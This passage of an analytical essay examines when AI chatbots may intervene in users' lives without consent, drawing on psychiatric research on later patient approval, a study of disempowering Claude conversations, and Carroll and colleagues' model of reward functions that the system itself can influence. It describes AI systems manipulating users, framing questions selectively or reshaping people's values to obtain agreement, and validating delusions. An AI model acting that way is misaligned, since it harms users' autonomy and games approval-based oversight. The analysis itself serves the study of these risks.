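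Emergencies are the hardest test of a consent requirement. Someone who has taken an overdose and stopped replying can't consent, and it would be wrong to let him die for that reason. Medicine has long made an exception for such cases, in which doctors treat an unconscious patient in urgent danger unless they know of a valid refusal. Since asking is impossible, the threshold for acting is *C*/(*B* + *C*), or about 0.03 with the crisis figures used above. Almost any reasonable estimate of the probability that he would want help exceeds that, so the exception hardly depends on how accurate the prediction is.

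A person who is still typing and refuses help is a harder case. Soft paternalism supports a short intervention if there are signs that he may kill himself and real doubt that he is deciding freely. Mill's bystander, similarly, may hold the man at the bridge long enough to speak to him. Soft paternalism doesn't support months of monitoring afterwards. With children, the rule also requires consent from someone else, usually a parent. A wish for secrecy from Adam Raine or Mathias Habib would not have settled whether adults should know.

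A different exception is needed when someone lacks the capacity to decide but is in no immediate danger. If the man planning his restaurant wrote no directive in June, he gave no answer in advance, and he can't give a sound one this week. The chatbot might then decline to help with the lease, which limits only its own assistance, and suggest that he show his sister the figures before signing. Whether to contact her without his knowledge is a decision for people who can examine him and are accountable for what they do.

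A system that may act without consent whenever it concludes that someone is in danger or has lost capacity has a loophole: it can act because it is confident of that conclusion, even if it isn't confident that the person would agree. Its action then still depends on a confidence threshold. The conditions for each exception therefore have to be ones that someone else can verify, such as a stated plan, a named method or a lack of further replies, and a person should review them before the system does anything intrusive. OpenAI already uses trained reviewers before it notifies a trusted contact, but there is no comparable review before a chatbot changes how it talks in response to a detected mood.

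### What developers and researchers have put in writing

Anthropic has adopted a version of the endorsement standard for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants the models to behave, states that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that such dependence isn't in her interest.

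Claude may therefore rely on inference as well as on what the person has said, and the passage doesn't specify how confident Claude must be or require it to ask. This matters less than it might, because the prescribed response is mild. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources. With the widow, that could mean listening to the story about the holiday in Wales and asking whether her sister was there too. The passage also mainly limits what Claude may encourage, and it doesn't permit Claude to override her.

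Other passages lean towards deference. Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", so it can voice concerns about a request but should then carry it out as the user wishes. It should care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Askell and colleagues call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one", and their answer depends largely on context.

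Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, and warns that a rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" could teach a model to protect itself at the user's expense. But Askell and colleagues favour firm rules where errors are severe, where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Contacting a person's relative because a system predicts the person would agree meets the first two conditions and arguably the third. By this reasoning, a firm rule should require actual consent for intrusive steps, even if the system uses judgment in the rest of the conversation.

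Anthropic already uses this kind of deference elsewhere in the document. It wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, which directly answers the problem of fully updated deference. However, the overseers are not the users, and Askell and colleagues say explicitly that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say. The document doesn't protect the widow's "no" in a comparable way.

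Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, would give her more of the authority. In *Positive Alignment*, they argue that AI should actively help people to flourish as well as avoid harming them. Because this aim invites paternalism, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals.

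That makes actual consent central, but agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every way of pursuing it. Suppose the widow turned on a setting in March that lets the chatbot help her "stay connected", and in October it plans to write to the choir's conductor. She has agreed to the aim but doesn't know about the letter. General permission can reasonably cover suggestions, but a system should ask separately before doing anything that reaches other people or can't be undone.

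Xu and colleagues are more suspicious of consent. A person may state her decision firmly while someone is coercing her, and a person who has gradually handed her judgment over to a chatbot may be quite content. They conclude that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy and tell developers never to treat agreement as authorisation. Taken literally, that instruction would make actual consent impossible, since every permission is an agreement. It is more useful as a warning that agreement counts only if the person had real alternatives and could have said no.

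They also want systems to respond to growing attachment before anyone complains, because users usually feel that things are going well. This seems to conflict with the endorsement check, under which the widow's contentment would count against calling her attachment a harm, but the conflict is smaller in practice because most of the measures they propose restrict the chatbot. It would keep a calm tone, use no endearments, and not claim to understand her as nobody else can. A developer doesn't need a user's permission to stop its product from claiming to be irreplaceable. Their suggestion that the system periodically redirect users towards other people is closer to an intervention, and a user who has declined three times should be able to turn it off.

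Xu and colleagues would probably accept that, since they require that users can dispute the system's assessment and that doing so changes what the system does. They also prefer reversible measures and want assessments to expire, so that one bad month doesn't label someone permanently. Together with their distrust of easy agreement, these requirements give a refusal much more weight than a yes. The exception is acute physical danger, when they say the system should interrupt the conversation, state the urgency plainly and tell the person how to get emergency help.

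## What people say after an intervention they did not want

When an AI system intervenes without permission, its developer may hope the person will agree later. Suppose the chatbot writes to the choir's conductor in October without asking the widow. She is furious when the conductor rings, but after two awkward conversations she goes back to rehearsals. In March she tells the chatbot she is glad it wrote. Agreement given after an unwanted intervention is called *retrospective ratification*. It seems to be better evidence than any prediction of what she would endorse, because she has now said what she thinks.

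It is easy to read too much into that answer, because she might mean that her withdrawal was harming her, that the letter did her good, or that the chatbot was entitled to send it. She could accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, she might agree that her withdrawal was harming her but still think the chatbot had no business writing to him.

### The "thank you" theory

Psychiatrists know this argument from disputes about committing people to hospital against their will. The American psychiatrist Alan Stone, in *Mental Health and Law* (1975), called it the "thank you" theory, because it predicts that patients who refuse treatment will later be grateful that doctors overrode them. Applied to a harm judgment, it runs as follows:

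1. The person rejects the harm judgment because the state itself impairs her judgment.
2. The intervention ends the state, and the impairment ends with it.
3. She now judges from a better position, since she has recovered and also knows how things turned out.
4. From that position, she agrees that the state was harming her.
5. Her later view therefore deserves more weight than her refusal, and the harm judgment was right.

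Every step is plausible for the man with bipolar disorder. The first step fails for the widow, because she could follow an argument as well in October as in March. She was competent to judge both before and after she changed her mind, so we need a further reason to count her later judgment as correct.

In "Justifying Paternalism" (1977), the philosopher Rosemary Carter gave later agreement a larger role, arguing that consent can justify a paternalistic act even if the person gives it afterwards. This *subsequent consent* would provide permission as well as evidence about harm. But nobody has it when they act. A chatbot that relies on the widow's future thanks is relying on a forecast, whereas the man's directive from June exists before anyone uses it. Carter's approach also seems to imply that a doctor who treats two similar patients in the same way wrongs only the one who isn't grateful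 afterwards. A defender could accept this, since a man who borrows his neighbour's ladder without asking may wrong her only if she minds. Yet when she tells him not to worry, she seems to be forgiving him for not asking, which is different from having lent him the ladder.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer made a more modest claim, which *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner and colleagues, 1999) quotes with approval. He argued that a patient's later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, this may show that doctors were right not to place too much weight on such refusals. This makes the "thank you" theory a claim about a policy, which researchers can test by counting how many patients later approve.

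### Agreement that the intervention produced

The count will be misleading if the intervention changes how people judge without restoring anything they had lost, as the robots' operations do in "With Folded Hands". Milder influences could also affect the widow's judgment. The chatbot may have described grief all winter as something to get past, or she may find it painful to think that an intrusion led her to a choir she now enjoys.

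An intervention can also produce agreement legitimately. If she changed her mind because the conductor told her how much the altos had missed her, she learned a relevant fact. What matters is whether she would have agreed even if the harm judgment had been wrong, and a short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *h* be the probability, before she says anything, that the judgment is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability after she thanks the system is

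*h* × P(thanks | right) / [*h* × P(thanks | right) + (1 − *h*) × P(thanks | wrong)].

Suppose *h* is 50%, and 70% of the people whom the system judges correctly thank it later.

| Share of wrongly judged people who thank the system anyway | Probability the judgment was right, given thanks | Probability it was right, given no thanks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 25% |
| 50% | 58% | 38% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |

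In the last row, most people are grateful, but their gratitude is not evidence that the intervention was right. The young man is in roughly that position, because he would sincerely approve whether he spent the year with the priest or with his former-believer friends. A developer can count how many users are grateful but usually can't observe how many would have been grateful for a mistake. A system that scores itself by people's final approval also has an incentive to increase the number who would be grateful for a mistake.

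### Values that were going to change anyway

The "thank you" theory depends on a defect in the original refusal. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, defends some paternalism without claiming any defect. He takes up the example of a woman who cares far more about her youth than her old age and saves nothing. She isn't confused, and she may foresee that she will condemn her choices when she is old. Davies calls such a change an *evaluative shift* and distinguishes it from ordinary regret. Someone who takes a sensible risk and loses may regret the outcome but still think the risk was worth taking, whereas the woman in old age rejects the values she acted on.

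According to Davies, three familiar objections to paternalism then lose much of their force. The first is that it is arrogant to claim to know a person's good better than she does. But she has special insight only into her present values. She can only forecast what she will value in forty years, and people who have watched many others grow old may forecast it better. The second objection is that paternalism takes away her control over her own life. But leaving her alone gives all the control to her younger self, because her older self will be too poor to live by her own values. The third is that interference disrespects her judgment. Davies replies that nobody has to call her judgment faulty. Her judgments at different times conflict, and he sees no reason why the earlier one should always take priority.

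Rescuing her in old age would avoid the paternalism, but Davies thinks other people may choose prevention if rescue would cost them much more. He also extends the argument from shifts that are certain to happen to those that are only likely. The law forbids people from endangering others even when nobody would have been hurt, and he thinks a serious enough risk to a person's later self can count in a similar way.

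He doesn't think every predictable change of mind justifies interference. Even if Jane will one day find her tattoo crass, it probably won't stop her from living by her new values, and many people go on liking their tattoos. A minimal version of his view would permit intervention when someone is at considerable risk of falling below a decent standard of living and rejecting the choice that put her there.

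Under this argument, the widow's future self has a claim only on matters that will affect her later. Lost friendships may qualify if they can't be recovered, but tonight's sorrow mostly doesn't, because she feels it now and may never suffer for it afterwards.

A further condition, which matters more for a chatbot, is that the person's later complaint must not depend on the intervention. The woman who neglects her old age was going to grow old whatever anybody did, so her complaint meets this condition. But if the widow comes to regard mourning as self-indulgent only because a chatbot taught her to, there was no future complaint to prevent, and the chatbot's influence is being justified by a judgment it produced. To use Davies's argument, the chatbot's developer would need to estimate her *baseline*, which is how her *evaluative state* (the beliefs, preferences and emotions from which she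 judges things) would have developed without the chatbot.

### What psychiatric patients say later

Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed 270 of them again some weeks after discharge, when no law obliged the patients to accept treatment. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed to be there now said that they hadn't.

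That supports the "thank you" theory, but less than it appears to. Many of the patients who saw no need for hospital had still gone in voluntarily. Among involuntary patients who had seen no need, 61% still saw none afterwards. Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds (44% did, compared with 72% of those who hadn't felt coerced). As a group, patients reported as much coercion at follow-up as at admission, and felt no better about having been admitted. Gardner and colleagues therefore found little evidence of gratitude, even among coerced patients who now thought they had needed treatment.

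Patients might have agreed in order to please someone or to avoid being sent back, though the interviewers presented themselves as researchers and promised confidentiality. A wish to please, or a better mood, should also have led patients to describe their admission as fairer and less coercive, and it didn't. That result can't rule out a narrower influence, such as weeks of doctors and relatives insisting that the patient had been ill. Gardner and colleagues raise another possibility, that some patients had been unsure all along and wouldn't admit it while others were pressing them. In that case, their later answer reveals a doubt they already had, and asking them more calmly at the start might have revealed it sooner.

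Dropout adds more uncertainty. About 104 of the original patients had seen no need for hospital, and the researchers lost touch with about 40 of them. The share who changed their minds would fall from 52% to 32% if none of those 40 did, and rise to 70% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, because the patients who dropped out resembled the others in diagnosis and initial views.

The largest study, EUNOMIA, followed involuntary patients in a dozen countries from 2003. Researchers asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed data on 2,030 patients from ten of those countries. Three months after admission, 1,353 of them answered, and 62.6% of those gave a rating above 5. Because a third did not answer, the figure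 for all 2,030 could be anywhere between 42% and 75%. About one in nine of those who answered were still in hospital and may have had reasons to sound cooperative.

Patients who had received medication by force were less likely to approve of their admission than the rest (57.7% compared with 64.6%). The difference remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis and symptoms, though seclusion and restraint showed no such association. In an analysis of 11 countries, approval at three months ranged from 46% in Örebro, Sweden, to 86% in Naples. Diagnosis, symptoms and social circumstances didn't explain the differences between countries, although some of the national samples were small. Some hospitals may choose more carefully whom to detain or treat patients more kindly, or people in different places may answer such questions differently. Approval would be a guide to whether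 a patient had needed to be there only if more careful selection explained the differences.

EUNOMIA's figures also include patients who never objected. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* reports that nearly a third of involuntary patients in Norway wanted to be in hospital when asked after admission. If a third of EUNOMIA's patients felt the same and kept that view, only about 44% of the others changed their minds, which is close to the 39% of involuntary patients who did so in the American study.

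Other research gives a wide range of answers. *Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission* (Katsakou and Priebe, 2006) reviewed 18 studies and found that most involuntary patients improved substantially. According to a summary of the review in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, between 33% and 81% later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. However, *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* (Kallert, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) reports significant but limited improvement in symptoms, and *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found only limited health and social gains over a year. Many patients may therefore approve of an admission that did them modest good.

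More time doesn't necessarily bring more agreement either. The Norwegian paper describes an English study in which 40% of the involuntary patients interviewed after a year thought their admission justified. In *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, an online survey in Japan, the figure was 68% among people whom a regional governor had ordered into hospital, but that was only 19 people. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports interviews with patients, over half of whom had undergone formal compulsory treatment. Many later accepted that inpatient or compulsory care had been necessary, especially for their nutrition, but their overall view of inpatient treatment was still negative. Patients can accept that treatment was necessary and still feel injured by it. In a study that *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites, 51% of committed patients and 38%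 of voluntary patients said at follow-up that the hospital had violated them as a person.

These results come from severely ill hospital patients whom clinicians had examined in person. There is no obvious reason to expect more agreement when a chatbot infers withdrawal from someone's messages. Rates of 40% to 65% are well within the range where a system should ask first, based on the illustrative figures for an ordinary intervention.

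The "thank you" theory must also account for patients who never agree that they needed treatment. They may still be ill, or the hospital may have been wrong about them, and Gardner and colleagues accept that some may have been right to see no need for treatment. If a doctor treats thanks as proof that he was right and continued objection as a symptom, no patient can show that the doctor was wrong. A developer could easily build a chatbot that interprets users' reactions in the same way.

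### Approval and regret in 1.5 million conversations

Psychiatric patients know that somebody intervened, but a chatbot's influence can be harder to notice, and people may welcome it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

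They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her values, or her actions conflict with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when that isn't what she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Deferring to a chatbot, or losing a skill because of it, doesn't count as disempowerment in itself.

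The definition of disempowerment is close to the endorsement check because, on this account, each person must discover her own values. The one difference is that a false belief counts as disempowering even if the person never objects to having it.

A transcript seldom shows someone's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from counts and from summaries of similar conversations.

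About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorting reality, as when Claude confirms a delusion. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe potential for distorting value judgments or actions was rarer. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

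The researchers also looked for signs that potential distortion had become actual, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found distortion of reality in 0.048% of conversations and distortion of action in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had validated. Most still expressed these beliefs, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. In another group of about 50, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

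The contrast makes sense, because someone who sends her sister a stilted message can see that it doesn't sound like her, and her sister's reply may soon confirm it, while someone who believes her neighbours are spying on her will see the end of a friendship as a lucky escape. Under the endorsement check, her lack of regret wouldn't settle whether she was harmed, because she doesn't have the facts that the reflection conditions require. But a system that used regret to find its mistakes would miss her case.

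User ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which someone had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average where value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but this is partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify those conversations.

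High ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more restrained reply. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer. If a woman wants an AI to word a difficult letter for her, and would still want that after thinking about it, the endorsement check gives no reason to call it harm.

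In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute it to the models. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or a different group of people may have been leaving ratings.

Approval matters beyond the conversation because developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. They use the scores of a *preference model*, which learns to predict which replies people would favour. To find out what such a model would encourage, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each and had another model label them. They then used *best-of-N* sampling, which picks the reply that the preference model scores highest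 out of *N*. As *N* increased, the share of disempowering replies among those picked should have risen if the preference model scored such replies higher than others, and fallen if it scored them lower.

The share barely changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, scored disempowering replies lower than the users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably protect against them. The test conversations weren't typical of real use, and the labels were noisy. Sometimes two replies with the same advice received different labels only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

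The main study also has limits. It covers one company's chatbot, and the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. The model's ratings came within one step of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-step scale. The model could rate a conversation moderate when a person would call it mild, and several main findings depend on that boundary. The study also examined each conversation alone, so it can't detect regret that came after the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound.

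The more likely harmed people are to express regret, the more strongly a person's silence suggests that she was not harmed. Suppose that half of a group have been harmed and that only they ever express regret. If 90% of the harmed people would do so, a person's silence lowers the probability that she was harmed from 50% to about 9%. If only 5% would, her silence lowers it to about 49%. When the harm is a false belief, the share who would express regret may be closer to 5%, and the people whom a chatbot has persuaded most thoroughly will be the least likely to complain.

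## How an optimiser can obtain a yes

A person's agreement is weaker evidence about her own good if the system that needs her agreement also influences it. An *optimiser* searches for the actions that score highest on its objective, including actions that affect people's answers unless a developer rules them out. It needn't intend to deceive anyone. If a yes from the widow raises its score, training will favour whatever tends to produce a yes. The system might find the one fair way of asking that gets a yes, which leaves her values unchanged, or it might change what she cares about until she agrees.

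### Choosing how to ask

Even careful reflection conditions leave a lot open. The chatbot can raise the subject on Sunday night or on Tuesday morning. It can mention the full voicemail before the statistics on loneliness or after them, and it can suggest that the widow think things over alone or with her sister. Suppose that 20 such procedures satisfy every condition the developer wrote down, and that each has an independent 30% chance of getting a yes. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

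1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.999.

Two procedures are enough for a 51% chance, and ten give 97%.

Real answers aren't independent, because a person who rejects a judgment on Sunday will often reject it on Tuesday too. In the extreme case, each person gives the same answer under every procedure, so 30% say yes to all 20, 70% say no to all 20, and searching gains nothing. In between, suppose that some people have a settled answer (30% of them yes) and that everyone else has a fresh 30% chance of saying yes each time. The correlation between any two answers then equals the share of people who are settled.

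| People with a settled answer | Chance of at least one yes in 20 | Share of yeses that are settled, after one procedure | Share of yeses that are settled, after a search through 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% | 55% |
| All | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Correlation therefore limits what a search can achieve, but the extra yeses all come from people who had no settled view, such as the young man who could go either way about his guilt. If half the population has a settled view, a yes from a single procedure reflects one about half the time, while a yes obtained through a search does so less than a quarter of the time.

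If the system can predict answers, it can try all 20 procedures on its model of the widow, then question her only once, using the procedure most likely to get a yes. The record will then contain one fair question and one sincere yes. A rule that she must reach much the same answer by any fair route would expose this, but only if somebody tries the other routes and counts the noes.

Li (2026) tested a small, artificial version of the problem in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. An assistant asks a simulated shopper with fixed preferences which of two features matters more, and the shopper answers honestly. A separate language model then recommends one of two products without knowing which has a sponsor. Across 40 cases, this model recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions, and 70% of the time when Li told the assistant to ask about the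 sponsored product's best feature and leave out its rival's. The change made the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

In one example, a shopper choosing between two pairs of headphones is asked whether comfort matters more than battery life. Both pairs have equally good battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better on a feature that the question leaves out. A shopper who cares mostly about comfort will truthfully choose comfort, but so will one who cares mostly about the omitted feature, and both will get the comfortable pair. A chatbot could do this to the widow by asking whether she cares more about her friends or about television. She would say her friends, which would seem to support the judgment that her withdrawal is harming her, although the question left out her husband's letters.

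Li also had a language model review 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. It rated the recommendation as fitting the shopper's answer in all 20, although in five the shopper had done noticeably worse than necessary. On a separate criterion, it flagged all 20 questions as one-sided. Someone auditing an endorsement check would therefore have to examine the questions, because a conclusion can follow correctly from the answer to a one-sided question.

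The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often real products use it. Li invented the shoppers and their payoffs, and had to instruct the assistant to ask one-sided questions. When Li told the assistant only that the platform would benefit from one product and that it should stay helpful, no recommendations changed.

### Acting where the prediction is too high

A system that predicts people's answers can also bias results in its own favour through its selection of whom to act on, even if it doesn't choose the questions. Suppose that 1,000 people each have an 80% chance of wanting an intervention. The predictor is right on average but noisy: it gives 250 of them a probability of 0.62, 500 of them 0.80 and 250 of them 0.98. If the system acts without asking whenever the predicted probability is above 0.97, it will act on exactly the 250 people whose probability it has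 overestimated. Its predictions imply that about five of them won't want the intervention, but the actual number will be about 50.

Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Valuing Winners* (2026) summarises it as an upward bias in the estimates of selected options. The bias grows with the number of options. Suppose the widow's true chance of ratifying is 60%, and a developer tries 20 prompts whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 79%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that researchers face the same problem when they pick the best-scoring of several prompts, and adds that it also arises in questionnaire design.

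A well-calibrated predictor would avoid the error with the 1,000 people, but developers check calibration on ordinary cases. A system that searches through people, prompts and moments for the highest estimate will tend to select unusual cases, where nobody has checked the predictor's calibration.

### When the system changes the judge

Selection does not work on people who have a settled no. To obtain a yes from them, a system has to change their answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically.

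The starting point is the Markov decision process, a standard model of a machine that makes a series of choices. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function* that scores every step. The machine looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a certain number of steps, called the *horizon*. The reward function stays fixed, so if it represents a person's judgments, the way she judges never changes in the model.

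Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in what they call a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*. It adds a set of evaluative states, which they call cognitive states, each with its own reward function. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probability

P(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

where *s* is the state of the world, θ is the person's evaluative state, *a* is the action, and *s*′ and θ′ are what the two states become. Each evaluative state can score any step, including steps the person takes while in a different one. The man with bipolar disorder can judge in June how he wants people to treat him when he is elated, and can judge the same treatment quite differently once he is.

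In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he comes to believe them; if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob scores each exposure at −100 and each step of inaction at +10, while influenced Bob scores them at +100 and −100. Natural Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he had come to believe them, while influenced Bob would want it always to show them, even if he had stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best according to every evaluative state the person could reach.

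Suppose the system scores each step by the state Bob is in at the time. Over two steps, exposing him both times scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, exposing him every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and doing nothing scores 30. A system that looks three or more steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

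Carroll and colleagues measure the system's influence on Bob against a baseline policy of always doing nothing. A policy influences him if it changes the probabilities of the evaluative states he goes through. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences him. This definition ignores intentions, so it includes side effects. It also doesn't separate good influence from bad, so a therapist who helped Bob out of a depression would count as influencing him. The baseline is hard to define for a chatbot, because leaving the widow without a reply at midnight may affect her as much as an answer would.

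### Ten weeks with the widow

The same structure produces a false yes in the endorsement check. Suppose the widow at first rejects the judgment that her sorrow harms her. Each week for ten weeks, the system can do nothing, persuade her that her sorrow is a harm, or intervene by steering her away from the subject of her husband. Persuading her takes one week, and she stays persuaded. Her original self scores persuasion at −2 and each intervention at −1. Her persuaded self scores persuasion and each intervention at +1. Both score doing nothing at 0.

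If the system persuades her in week one and intervenes in the other nine, the total depends on who does the scoring.

| Who scores each week | Persuasion | Nine interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self she is at the time | −2 | +9 | +7 |
| Her final self | +1 | +9 | +10 |
| Her original self | −2 | −9 | −11 |

Doing nothing scores 0 in every row. A system that defers to her current or final self will therefore persuade her and then intervene, while one that defers to her original self will do nothing. If both selves must rate a plan at least as highly as doing nothing, only doing nothing qualifies, because her original self gives every other plan a negative score.

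If only her final approval counts, the system could intervene for nine weeks over her protests, persuade her in the tenth and still score +10. A developer who judged interventions only by whether users were eventually grateful would be using this objective.

With her current self as the judge, a stronger objection to persuasion only delays the point at which it beats doing nothing. Persuading her first scores *H* − 3 over *H* weeks, so it beats doing nothing from the fourth week. If she scored persuasion at −100 instead of −2, that point would come in week 102, nearly two years later. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two evaluative states, a one-way change between them and no randomness. If the average score after the change can exceed the best average available without it, a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to bring the change about.

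The example assumes that one week of persuasion is certain to work. Finding out how far chatbots can actually shift people's judgments takes experiments.

### Eight objectives and how each fails

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might use when a person's judgments can change. Most correspond to a kind of endorsement. The third column gives the policy each objective would produce in the ten-week example, assuming the widow's views would have stayed the same without the system.

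| Objective | Whose endorsement counts | What happens to the widow | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Present: her self at each moment | Persuasion, then interventions | Makes it worthwhile to turn her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | Final: her last self judges everything | Persuasion at some point, interventions in every other week | Ignores all earlier objections |
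| Initial reward | Initial: her first self judges everything | Nothing | Locks in her starting views, good or bad, and can still lead to influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the system | Nothing | Can't help her improve on that course, and can still lead to influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Present, but the system must leave the course of her views unchanged | Nothing | Often leaves the system almost nothing it may do |
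| Myopic reward | Present, looking one step ahead | Nothing | Overlooks later costs, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Idealised: one self whom the developer regards as the right judge | Depends on the chosen self | Somebody has to choose, and the result can still lead her away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Unanimous: no self she could reach may prefer inaction | Nothing | May forbid all action when her selves disagree |

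Five of the eight leave the widow alone, but mainly because she wants that at the start of the example. If an earlier chatbot had already convinced her that grief is an illness, initial reward and myopic reward would both recommend an intervention every week. Likewise, if the system meets Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, initial reward recommends keeping him one. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he would say that he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his initial views would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

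Deferring to the original self doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and, once he has come to hate being a poet, keep him there because his original self would have wanted it. The same can happen when a developer selects an idealised self as the judge, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolation, because a plan that the idealised self approves of may still turn the actual person into somebody quite different.

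An optimiser that looks only one step ahead won't pursue plans like the ten-week one, but it can still use quick forms of influence, such as clickbait headlines or flattering replies. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues show that a video service that picks one clip at a time can end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead, if it chooses each clip for the longest predicted viewing session and retrains on the results.

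They regard the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings as similar to final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it. Without special precautions, training could favour replies that win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

Summing real-time rewards assumes that scores from different selves are on the same scale. If they are, perhaps the sum is right to give so much weight to influenced Bob's enjoyment of his conspiracy theories, since the person living through a moment is arguably the one who should judge it. Another of the paper's examples shows what can happen if they aren't. A person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction totals 50, but influencing the person until the last step totals 185, because the influenced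 self gives higher scores to both options. A system that maximises the total therefore influences the person, even though both selves prefer inaction.

Natural Bob could try to protect himself by scoring exposure at −1,000 instead of −100. But influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and the model has no rule for where this should stop.

### What unanimity allows

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to avoid choosing between a person's selves. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires a policy's expected value to be at least as high as that of inaction when judged from every evaluative state the person could reach. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other qualifying policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

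This can allow a lot of influence over who a person becomes. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, even though doing so will affect who Taylor becomes.

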